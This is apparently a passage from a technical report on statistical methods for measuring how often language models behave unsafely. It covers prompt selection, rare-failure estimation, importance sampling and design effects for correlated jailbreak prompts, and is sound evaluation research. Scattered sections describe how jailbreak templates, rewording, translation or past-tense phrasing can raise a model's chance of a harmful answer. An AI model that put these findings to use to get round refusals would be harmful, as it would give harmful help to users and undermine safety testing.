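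Choosing among 128 candidate sets can slightly distort each prompt's chance of inclusion, so the plain average can be slightly biased. But the method only chooses among random samples, so a poor probe mostly wastes effort and cannot skew the whole sample towards one kind of prompt, as a greedy rule can. This probably explains why BestRand kept its advantage on stronger and newer models, while the other methods fitted to the same results did worse than random sampling.

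### Estimating a rate is different from ranking models

Ling and colleagues emphasise that random subsets occasionally produce large errors for many models at once. If a subset happens to contain too many hard questions, every model's score comes out too low. Let each of $M$ models have a score with standard error $s_1$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The standard error of their average score is

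$$s = s_1\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}} .$$

With 20 models and a correlation of 0.4, this is 66% of the standard error for one model, compared with 22% if the errors were independent. Testing more models on the same questions therefore does little to average out an unlucky subset. For a single model, $s = s_1$, which is just the ordinary uncertainty of a random sample.

Errors shared by two models matter much less for rankings because they cancel when the models are compared. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of $s_1\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, which is 63% of the standard error of either score when the correlation $\rho$ is 0.8. A subset can rank two models correctly while overstating both failure rates, so a good ranking result is weak evidence that a method can estimate a failure rate.

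Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, selected tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They looked for subsets that gave the same pattern of results across past agents as the full benchmark. They needed 50 of the 295 tasks in OSWorld to keep a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full results when they left out one agent at a time. For the harder OSWorld 2.0, they needed 52 of the 63 tasks. A small benchmark of long, varied tasks may have very few redundant tasks to remove.

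Random sampling is also competitive for ranking models of similar accuracy. Kawano and colleagues cite Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2026), who found that ranking such models reliably takes so many questions that random subsets do about as well as selected ones.

### How far this evidence applies to unsafe behaviour

None of these studies used BALD or BatchBALD to choose prompts for estimating how often a model behaves unsafely. The closest evidence on these two criteria comes from Yao and colleagues' determinant methods and Smola's entropy criterion, and it is mostly unfavourable. But both measured similarity or correlation between capability questions, and neither built a surrogate model of failures and updated it between batches, as an evaluator using BatchBALD would.

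There is also little evidence from tasks with similar subject matter. Berrada and colleagues included a hate-speech task, but it tested whether the model could recognise hate speech in sentences from a white-supremacist forum, not whether it would refuse to write it. With the strongest target model, two of the three surrogates did slightly worse than random sampling on that task. Ling and colleagues included CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity test suite, among their 70 benchmarks.

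A stratified estimate is unbiased whatever the subject of the prompts, but how much it reduces the number of test prompts needed depends on how well a surrogate predicts failures. On an academic question, a weaker model's low confidence is a fair sign that the question is difficult. Whether a model refuses a harmful request depends more on how its developer trained it than on how difficult the request is. A weaker model from another company might comply with requests that the target always refuses, or fail to understand an elaborate jailbreak that works on the target.

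Zero entropy also means something different in safety tests. On the benchmarks of Liu and colleagues, a surrogate that gives the same answer ten times is usually right. On a harmful request, a surrogate has zero entropy whether it refuses all ten times or complies all ten times, so their method would put both kinds of prompt in the same stratum. An evaluator should separate them, since the prompts the surrogate complies with are much more likely to expose a failure. Stratifying by the share of the surrogate's responses that are unsafe would do this with no other change to the method.

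The surrogate's responses need grading as well. Liu and colleagues used a program to compare short answers, which costs almost nothing. A safety pool of 10,000 prompts with ten responses each would require 100,000 judgements about whether a response was harmful. An automated grader could make them. Its mistakes would make the strata less useful but would not bias the estimate, as long as people graded the final sample.

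## Does choosing prompts help when failures are rare?

Choosing prompts can make rare failures much easier to find, but it makes the failure rate easier to estimate only if the surrogate can predict where nearly all the failures are. Most examples so far have used a failure rate of 2%. At a rate of one in a thousand, a random sample of a few hundred prompts will probably contain no failures, so it can't be used to train a surrogate that needs examples of them.

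Failures are often this rare in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, an automated grader flagged disallowed sexual content in 0.11% of responses, harassment in 0.063% and self-harm content in 0.0037%. On prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had caused trouble, the rates were 6.7%, 21% and 1.3%. Evaluators are therefore likely to face rare failures when their prompt pool resembles real traffic, or when a model resists almost every prompt in a red team's pool.

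### How many random prompts it takes

An error of half a percentage point is small if the true rate is 20% but too large to be useful if it is 0.1%, so for rare failures the standard error has to be judged relative to the rate. Getting a standard error of 10% of the rate takes about $100(1-p)/p$ random prompts, by the formula from the start of the report. That is about 100,000 prompts at a rate of one in a thousand, compared with 4,900 at 2%, and 2.7 million at the self-harm rate of 3.7 in 100,000. Each of these samples would contain about 100 failures, because the relative precision depends on how many failures the evaluator sees. At a rate of one in a thousand, finding each failure takes about a thousand labels.

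Suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts contains ten failures, a true rate of 0.1%. An evaluator who grades 200 prompts at random has an 82% chance of finding no failures and estimating the rate as zero. Finding one failure gives an estimate of 0.5%, five times the true rate, and finding more gives an even higher estimate.

The standard error in this example is 0.22 percentage points, less than a quarter of what it was at a rate of 2%. That is good enough if the evaluator only needs to know that the rate is well below 5%. Rare failures are hard to measure when the evaluator has to distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, which is the difference between 1,000 and 100 failures a day for a product that answers a million prompts a day. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, make a similar distinction for classifiers. Random sampling estimates overall accuracy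 fairly well, but estimating what share of a rare class the classifier finds takes a number of labels inversely proportional to how common the class is.

### What a clean result can establish

If a model fails on a share $p$ of prompts, and the test prompts are independent draws, the chance that it passes $n$ in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound after a clean result is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

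$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$, so statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. With no failures in that many prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. With no failures in 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%. For the 300 election prompts that Claude Opus 5 passed, it is 0.99%.

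Passing all 520 prompts puts an upper bound on a model's failure rate but doesn't estimate the rate itself. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520, and one that fails once in ten thousand has a 95% chance. Both would usually pass and get the same bound.

Kaur's analysis, from July 2026, works out how far a clean result should change someone's mind. It compares two hypotheses, that the model fails at a worrying rate $p$ or at a lower, acceptable rate $rp$. A clean result multiplies the odds of the worrying hypothesis by

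$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n}.$$

Suppose $r = 0.5$, so that the acceptable failure rate is half the worrying one, and the evaluator initially considers both equally likely. If the worrying rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, finding no failures on 520 prompts lowers the probability of the worrying rate from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 44%.

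To multiply the odds by a chosen factor $\tau$ or less, the evaluator needs about $-\ln\tau/\big(p(1-r)\big)$ prompts. Kaur turns this round to find the lowest failure rate about which a clean result can be informative, given the largest affordable number of prompts $N_{\max}$:

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)} .$$

If $r = 0.5$ and the evaluator wants to halve the odds, the boundary is 0.0014% (about one in 72,000) with 100,000 prompts and 0.46% with 300. Aiming to cut the odds tenfold with 300 prompts raises the boundary to 1.5%. The table gives Kaur's sample sizes for $r = 0.5$.

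| What a clean result should achieve | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worrying rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a model at this rate less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

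A few hundred prompts can therefore give good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost none against a rate of 0.1%. The rows about odds depend on the choice of $r$, and their numbers would halve if the alternative were a model that never fails. But the numbers in every row would still grow tenfold each time the failure rate falls tenfold.

Kaur assumes the prompts are approximately independent trials. Prompts written from shared templates provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts, and Kaur's correction for this requires larger samples.

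When failures are rare enough, finding one provides more evidence than finding none. With 520 prompts and $r = 0.5$, the two results provide equal evidence at a failure rate of about 0.13%. At a rate of one in ten thousand, finding no failures provides 0.04 bits of evidence, while finding one provides 0.96. This is a good reason to look for failures deliberately.

### What selection can add

According to Williams and colleagues, even a sample of about 700,000 responses could reliably reveal new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred more than about three times in 100,000. For rarer failures, they propose sampling likely failures more often and then correcting for the bias. The methods already described differ greatly in how well they can do this.

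Criteria based on uncertainty need a surrogate trained on some failures. A BALD score cannot exceed the entropy of the surrogate's average prediction, which is only 0.011 bits for a prompt with a predicted failure probability of 0.1%. If the training data has no examples of the kind of attack that works, the surrogate gives prompts that use it the same low failure probability as thousands of harmless ones, so BALD, BatchBALD and predictive entropy don't favor them. Training on two hundred more passing results would mostly lower the predicted failure probability for all prompts.

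Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested a simulated humanoid robot that had learned to stand. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting enough falls to train a failure predictor would have taken far more episodes than the training itself. They instead trained the predictor on data from earlier versions of the robot's controller, which fell more often. A safety team could similarly train a predictor on labels from older or weaker models. Uesato and colleagues caution that this approach is not enough if the final system's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

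Choosing prompts with diverse text doesn't solve the problem either, because a region that holds a thousandth of the pool gets no extra weight for being different. Suppose the ten failures in the earlier pool are all close variants of one attack. A DPP with equal inclusion probabilities gives each prompt a 2% chance of selection, so a sample of 200 contains 0.2 failures on average, the same as under simple random sampling. Even if the DPP never draws two of the ten together, the chance of catching at least one rises only from 18% to 20%, and the standard error falls from 0.22 to 0.20 percentage points. Facility location would probably select none of the ten, since they make up so little of the pool. The k-center method might pick one if their wording were unusual enough, but it would also pick every other unusual prompt.

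Oversampling predicted failures can do much better. Suppose a pool of a million prompts contains 1,000 failures, and a surrogate flags 10,000 prompts as risky. The table shows how many labels the evaluator needs for a 10% relative error if the labels are split optimally between flagged and unflagged prompts (Neyman allocation).

| Share of all failures that the surrogate flags | Failure rate, flagged | Failure rate, unflagged | Labels needed |
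|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no better than chance) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99,900 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.051% | 59,600 |
| 90% | 9% | 0.010% | 16,400 |
| 99% | 9.9% | 0.001% | 3,800 |

Oversampling the prompts that a surrogate flags helps only to the extent that the surrogate predicts failures correctly. A surrogate that finds half the failures reduces the number of labels needed by only 40%. One that finds 90% of them reduces it by 84%, but more than three-quarters of the remaining labels go to unflagged prompts, to measure the 10% it missed. Even with the best surrogate in the table, the evaluator would still need thousands of labels.

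With 200 labels and the surrogate that finds 90% of failures, the best split is 45 flagged prompts and 155 unflagged ones. The sample would contain about four failures, compared with 0.2 in a random sample. In most runs the estimate would be around 0.09%, close to the true rate of 0.1%. But in about one run in 64, the unflagged prompts would include a failure, which would raise the estimate by 0.64 percentage points.

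The usual outcome also gives the evaluator a weaker guarantee. If all 155 unflagged prompts pass, the rule of three bounds the failure rate among unflagged prompts at 1.9%. A random sample of 200 with no failures would have bounded the rate for the whole pool at 1.5%. Moving labels to the flagged group improves the estimate of the failures the surrogate predicted but loosens the bound on those it did not predict, so it would be better to report results for the two groups separately.

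### Surrogates in reliability engineering

Engineers have long had to estimate small failure probabilities, such as the chance that a structure gives way under random loads, from a few runs of a slow simulation. A common approach is active Kriging Monte Carlo simulation (AK-MCS), where Kriging is another name for a Gaussian surrogate. The survey *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) describes AK-MCS as a cornerstone of the field, and later variants combine it with other ways of sampling rare events.

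The simulation returns a safety margin $g$, which is zero or negative if the structure fails. The engineer draws a large random population of loads, runs the simulation on a few, and fits a surrogate that predicts a margin $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of the others. The engineer next simulates the load with the smallest $|\mu|/\sigma$, where the surrogate's prediction of whether the structure fails is least certain. When this ratio is at least 2 for every load, the engineer stops and reports the share of the population with a predicted margin of zero or less.

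Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026), in *AK-MCS-C2*, tested choosing inputs on a standard two-dimensional problem with a failure rate of 0.446%. Over 50 repetitions, the median estimate was 0.445% and the median number of simulation runs was 59. Individual estimates varied by about 18.5%. Random sampling would need about 6,500 runs to be as precise.

That saving depends on conditions that test prompts rarely meet. A structure's safety margin changes smoothly, so even a safe run shows how close the structure came to failing and which changes would bring it closer. A refusal usually doesn't provide this information. A grader's score for how much a response helped an attacker might, if scores rise gradually as prompts get closer to a working attack.

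The method also becomes unreliable when failures come from separate regions and the surrogate has missed one. In Yeh (2026), *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, the surrogate failed to learn at least one such region in 198 runs, all of which underestimated the failure probability. Of these, 17 met the stopping rule, with estimates between 38% and 89% of the reference value. For an evaluator, the equivalent of a missed region is an unfamiliar jailbreak. The surrogate's estimated uncertainty could be low across the whole pool even if it had learned nothing about that jailbreak.

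### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

The best way to find a failure differs from the best way to estimate how often failures happen. Uesato and colleagues show that someone who knew every situation's failure probability would find a failure fastest by running the most dangerous situation repeatedly, but they would learn nothing about the overall rate. To estimate that rate, they should follow the same square-root rule as for LURE.

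Random testing took a median of 110,000 episodes to make the humanoid fall, while testing guided by the predictor took 33. In a driving simulator, the median fell from 1,000 episodes to five. These medians are for finding a single failure, so an evaluator should not expect a similar reduction when estimating a failure rate.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, make the same point about automated red teaming, which can find severe and varied failures but does not measure how probable they are. If a search tries 5,000 prompts and 40 succeed, the 0.8% is the search's success rate rather than an estimate of how often the model fails. A more effective search would have a higher success rate against the same model.

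Eshra and colleagues' method, RARETRAP, searches in stages and keeps track of the probability. To estimate how often a model writes an extremely long response, for example, an evaluator draws random prompts, keeps the 10% with the longest responses, and generates similar prompts whose responses are at least as long as the shortest response kept. The evaluator then repeats this with a higher length threshold. If it takes three such stages to reach the target length, the probability is about $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. The method produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

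Eshra and colleagues measured only excessive length and repetition, which increase gradually, whereas a label of 0 or 1 has no intermediate thresholds. RARETRAP also generates its prompts by converting random numbers into strings of tokens, so its probabilities apply to that artificial distribution. Eshra and colleagues describe these probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often something happens in deployment.

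A search that finds nothing can still be evidence of safety. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One unsuccessful campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. When the worrying failure rate is one in a thousand, it would take a clean result on about 4,400 passive prompts to cut the odds as much. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, an unsuccessful campaign would be much weaker evidence of safety. The whole campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts it used, and the evaluator has to measure its success rate on a model known to be dangerous.

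### Rare responses to one prompt

A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because a prompt causes it only occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the second case. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

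Sampling that many responses is expensive, so they use importance sampling. They make a modified version of the model that is more willing to give harmful answers, sample responses from it, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For a prompt $c$ and sampled responses $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the estimated probability of a harmful response is

$$\hat Q(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i;c),$$

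where $p$ is the probability under the original model, $q$ is the probability under the modified one, and $h$ is 1 if a judge model finds the response harmful and 0 otherwise. If 50 of 500 responses are harmful, and each was a thousand times less likely under the original model, the estimate is $50 \times 0.001/500$, or one in 10,000. Direct sampling of 500 responses would have a 95% chance of finding nothing.

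The estimate is unbiased if the modified model can produce every harmful response that the original can. Angell and colleagues matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and reported estimates of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. The lowest estimates are hard to check because, at that rate, the reference sample of 10,000 responses would contain only one failure on average. The researchers left out requests that had no failures in the reference sample.

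As with LURE, a rare draw with a huge weight can ruin the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the cause under-coverage, meaning the modified model seldom produces some failures the original can produce. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) found that reweighting gave large errors when insecure code could take several forms. Their alternative measures the failure rate in a less safe version of the model and extrapolates back to the safer one. It estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 labelled responses, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the reference. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a thousand from one in 100,000, but not to detect a 50% improvement.

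These methods need access to the model's internals or its exact word probabilities, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and gives more of the budget to half-written responses that seem likely to turn harmful, but it also uses the model's internal signals to identify those responses. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a lower bound on the number of responses a model can give to a prompt before an unsafe one appears. The bound should hold for a chosen share of future prompts, such as 90%, provided that they are drawn independently from the same population as the prompts used for calibration.

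How much this helps with the overall failure rate depends on where the rarity lies. Let $q_c$ be the failure probability of prompt $c$. The variance of a single label splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[q_c(1-q_c)\big]}_{\text{luck within a prompt}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q_c)}_{\text{differences between prompts}} .$$

Measuring each prompt's failure probability exactly removes the error from chance variation in the model's responses, but not the error from sampling prompts. The table shows how many random prompts are needed for a 10% relative error in three populations, each with an overall failure rate of 0.1%.

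| Population | One response per prompt | Each prompt's probability known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 0.1% of the time | 99,900 | 1 |
| One prompt in 100 fails 10% of the time | 99,900 | 9,900 |
| One prompt in 1,000 always fails | 99,900 | 99,900 |

Importance sampling over responses therefore complements the choice of prompts but cannot replace it. It also requires more grading, since 500 responses to each of 200 prompts need 100,000 judgements. Angell and colleagues used judge models to grade the responses, and they list the judge models' mistakes and the fixed sets of prompts as limitations.

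Their results suggest that prompts differ greatly in how often they produce harmful answers. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective, and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings. An evaluator who tested only the original wording, however precisely, would have missed almost all of the risk from that request.

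## Where do independence assumptions fail for related attack prompts?

Most attack prompts are closely related to others, because a red team typically rewrites a request that the model should refuse with several attack methods, or fits many requests into one template. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) started from 264 requests and analysed eleven attack methods. Crossing every request with every method gives 2,904 attack prompts. Each belongs to two prompt families, the prompts that share its request and the prompts that share its attack. The 11,167 test cases in the safety suite in *Thomson* (2026) come from only 3,867 original prompts.

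Selection criteria, standard errors and confidence bounds all assume some form of independence. Related prompts violate only some of these assumptions, so the right correction depends on which one has failed.

### Causes missing from the surrogate

BatchBALD treats labels as independent once the surrogate's parameters are known. That suits the images Kirsch and colleagues used, because the label of one handwritten 7 doesn't affect the label of another. For attack prompts, the assumption holds only if the parameters explain everything that prompts in the same family have in common. For example, if the developer has recently trained the model to resist one template and the surrogate can't represent that change, prompts with the template will pass together more often than the surrogate predicts.

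Suppose two equally plausible parameter settings predict failure rates of 10% and 90% for several prompts from the same family. BatchBALD assigns 0.53 bits of information to the first prompt, 0.21 to the second and 0.12 to the third. If the prompts in fact always share an outcome, the second and third add nothing. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 under each setting, the second adds 0.08 bits. An unrelated prompt that adds 0.15 bits should then be chosen before the second, but BatchBALD would rank it lower.

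The surrogate's conclusions are also too strong. After failures on the first two prompts, it assigns the second setting a probability of 98.8%. The correct probability is 94% with a correlation of 0.5, and 90% with identical outcomes, the same as after one failure. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), on Bayesian active learning with a wrong model, warns that the posterior becomes unreliable or biased when the assumed data distribution does not match the real one.

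Experimenters have the same problem when they choose when to measure a changing system. *Optimal experimental design for parameter estimation in the presence of observation noise* (2025) found that the best measurement times changed greatly when the noise was correlated, because two observations close together then give less information about the parameters. Most of the best times were evenly spaced over the first half of the experiment. BatchBALD would make a similar adjustment if the surrogate included the correlation.

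### A random draw from a fixed pool

If the evaluator only wants to estimate the pool's failure rate, correlation between prompts does not make a simple random sample less precise. The variance of the estimate depends only on the failure rate, the sample size and the size of the pool. Suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts consists of 400 families of 25, and the model fails on every prompt in eight families and on none of the others. The failure rate is 2%, and a random sample of 200 prompts has a standard error of 0.98 percentage points, the same as if the pool's 200 failing prompts were unrelated.

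This protection comes from drawing prompts individually. If the evaluator instead drew eight whole families, also 200 prompts, the sample would most likely contain no failing family. The standard error for the same pool would be 4.9 points.

Correlation also matters when the evaluator extends the result to attacks outside the pool, because the families are then themselves a sample of all the attacks someone might have written. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises work by Keller and colleagues, shows the effect of generalising in this way from a benchmark of science questions. Intervals for the full population of questions are wider than those for the fixed benchmark because they allow for the choice of questions, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in the population.

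### The design effect

Suppose an evaluator draws $k$ families at random from a large population and grades $m$ prompts from each, so that $n = km$. Each label has variance $p(1-p)$. Two labels from the same family have correlation $\rho$, and labels from different families are independent. The variance of the sample's failure rate is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $n^2$. There are $n$ variances and $n(m-1)$ ordered pairs of prompts from the same family, so

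$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n\,p(1-p)+n(m-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)\Big]=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give the same variance.

When labels are 0 or 1 and one prompt fails, another from its family fails with probability $p+\rho(1-p)$, where $p$ is the failure rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between labels in the same family. At a failure rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.3, that probability is 33.5%.

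The table applies the formula to these values.

| Families | Prompts in each | Total prompts | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.0 | 500 | 1.0 |
| 250 | 2 | 500 | 1.3 | 385 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.2 | 227 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 8.2 | 61 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 75.7 | 66 | 2.7 |

If outcomes within each attack family have a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, 500 prompts split evenly among $k = 20$ families carry about as much information as 61 independent prompts. Writing ten times as many variants of the same 20 attacks barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed $k/\rho$, which is about 67 here.

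Grading all 10,000 prompts in the pool of 400 families gives the pool's failure rate exactly, but only estimates the rate in a wider population. By the same formula, the standard error of that estimate would be 0.14 points if the prompts were independent draws from the population, but it is 0.40 with a correlation of 0.3 within families. Correlation matters less in a random sample of 200 prompts because each one has, on average, only about 0.5 other prompts from its family in the sample. The standard error for the population therefore rises only from 0.99 points to 1.06.

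### Which correlation, and which families?

The correlation must be calculated from pass-or-fail labels, even if the grader first scores each response for harmfulness and then applies a cutoff. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that scores and labels can have very different correlations. On a set of reading questions grouped by paragraph, a question-answering model's scores had an estimated correlation of almost zero within paragraphs. When Noonan turned the scores into labels by splitting them at the 90th percentile, the correlation was 0.064. Labels can also be less correlated than scores. In a Gaussian model where scores have a correlation of 0.6, the correlation is 0.27 between labels that mark the top 5% and 0.18 between labels that mark the top 1%.

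A dataset's effective sample size depends on the statistic being estimated. In Noonan's collection of documents, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to 217 independent observations for the median and 621 for the 95th percentile. An evaluator who reports mild and severe failures separately needs a design effect for each.

If the correlation is positive, unequal family sizes make the estimate less precise, because $m$ in the formula becomes $\sum_j m_j^2/\sum_j m_j$, where $m_j$ is the size of family $j$, which gives large families more weight. Ten families of 45 and ten of 5 also contain 500 prompts and have an average size of 25, but their weighted size is 41, so the effective sample size falls from 61 to 38. Noonan's result assumes that family size is unrelated to the outcome. Red teams often write more variants of attacks that work, so the average prompt in their pool is more likely to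 succeed than the average attack. Correcting the variance does not remove this bias.

Crossed families need another term. With $S$ requests, $A$ attack methods, a correlation of $\rho_S$ between prompts that share a request and one of $\rho_A$ between prompts that share an attack, the design effect is

$$1+(A-1)\rho_S+(S-1)\rho_A .$$

An evaluator who combines 264 requests with eleven attacks gets 2,904 prompts. If results for prompts that share a request or an attack have a correlation of 0.1, a guess made only to show the scale, the variance of the estimated failure rate is 28.3 times what it would be for independent prompts. The 2,904 prompts would then carry as much information as about 103 independent ones. Almost all of the loss comes from having only eleven attacks. If the evaluator claims only to have measured resistance to those eleven, the correlation from shared attacks no longer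 adds to the variance, and the effective sample size is 1,452.

### Similar wording, different outcomes

Attack prompts in the same family often succeed together, but not always. At a failure rate of 5% and a within-family correlation of 0.3, two-thirds of the prompts related to a successful attack are still refused. A single refusal is even less informative, since it lowers the chance that a related prompt succeeds only from 5% to 3.5%. A surrogate that predicts nearly identical outcomes within a family would wrongly rate the whole family as safe after one refusal.

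In the experiments on rare responses, rewording alone raised the chance of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) found that sensitivity to small changes in a question systematically inflates or deflates performance estimates on existing benchmarks, even for GPT-4.1, a leading model at the time. Kaur distinguishes refusing a particular wording from avoiding the harm in general. A model may refuse a request as worded in the benchmark but comply when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense.

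An attack can also make a harmful response less likely. Across the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested, attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the attack prompts than to the plain requests. The style of the attack may have triggered refusals, or the models may have failed to interpret the altered prompts correctly. The automated graders may also have scored responses to the two kinds of prompt differently.

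Attack templates seem to predict success better than individual prompts do. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared models trained on 25 data recipes. Only 0.5% of the prompts worked consistently on all of them, with a vulnerability score of at least 0.9 on every model. Yet the rankings of templates by success correlated at 0.71 between models trained on different recipes. Labels from an earlier model may therefore help an evaluator decide which templates to sample more heavily, while giving little guidance about which prompts within those templates will succeed.

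In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) sent attack prompts from 11 harmful categories to 82 models and measured how much the models' responses differed in each category. Categories with similar text produced similar patterns of difference between models, with a correlation of 0.649. This supports using categories to compare models, but it does not show that two similar prompts will have the same outcome on one model.

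Assuming that related prompts are always positively correlated can overstate the uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose exactly one of the 25 wordings in every family succeeds. The failure rate is 4%, the correlation within families is $-1/24$, and the design effect for sampling whole families is zero, because every family has the same 4% rate. Real families are unlikely to be so regular, but the example shows why evaluators need to estimate the correlation from outcomes and not from the similarity of the text.

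### Prompts written in response to earlier answers

A skilled red-teamer reads each answer before writing the next prompt, so the prompts in a campaign depend on earlier answers and together count as one trial. According to Kaur, a second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over. Counting each prompt in a hundred-prompt campaign as a separate trial inflates the sample size a hundredfold, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the evidence formulas in their own favour.

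The share of successful prompts is a poor estimate of the failure rate even if every attempt has the same independent chance of success. Suppose that chance is 5% and the tester stops at the first success. A campaign with $K$ attempts reports a success rate of $1/K$, and the average of that rate over many campaigns is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac1K\right]=\frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}\approx 16\%.$$

Some campaigns succeed on the first or second attempt, and their high success rates raise the average. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

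Adaptive selection from a fixed pool avoids this problem if the evaluator knows the probability of every draw and uses LURE. LURE can't be used when a person invents a new prompt after reading an answer, because the probability of that prompt is unknown.

Automated searches can also be dependent by accident. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared defences by running a random search for successful attacks against each one. In an earlier version, the searches used the same stream of random numbers. Two defences that neither rejected a candidate nor changed the search's objective therefore faced the same sequence of prompts, and their results differed only because of grading noise. The later version gives every search its own seed, and at most 2% of the final prompts match in any comparison. It also measures how often repeated searches succeed on the same requests with no defence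 in place, because some requests are easier to get a model to answer.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead corrects for redundancy after the search. It describes each candidate attack by its building blocks, leaves out the blocks common to all candidates, and measures the overlap between each pair as the number of blocks they share divided by the number that either contains. With these overlaps in a matrix $\mathbf R$ and a weight $w_v$ for each candidate, the effective number of candidates is

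$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_v w_v\big)^2}{\mathbf w^\top\mathbf R\,\mathbf w}.$$

If all the weights are equal and every pair has overlap $r$, this reduces to $n/[1+(n-1)r]$, the effective sample size of a single family. Ten candidates that overlap by half count as about 1.8 independent ones. The calculation assumes that overlap in construction reflects correlation in outcomes, which the experiments on rewording give reason to doubt.

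### Repeated responses to one prompt

Responses to the same prompt can be correlated, just as responses to related prompts can. Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests, for example, ran 61 prompts ten times each. If responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 5.5, and the 610 responses would give about as much information as 111 independent ones. At the reported refusal rate of 90.3%, the standard error for similar requests in general would be 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if all the responses were independent. Repeating the same 61 prompts more times could not raise the effective sample size above 122.

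*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* says that repeating prompts shifts the unit of analysis from the prompt to the single response. Reports do not always distinguish the two. Kaur gives a historical example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. On a held-out set of 328 harmful prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. Counting each prompt as a trial gives a failure rate of 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

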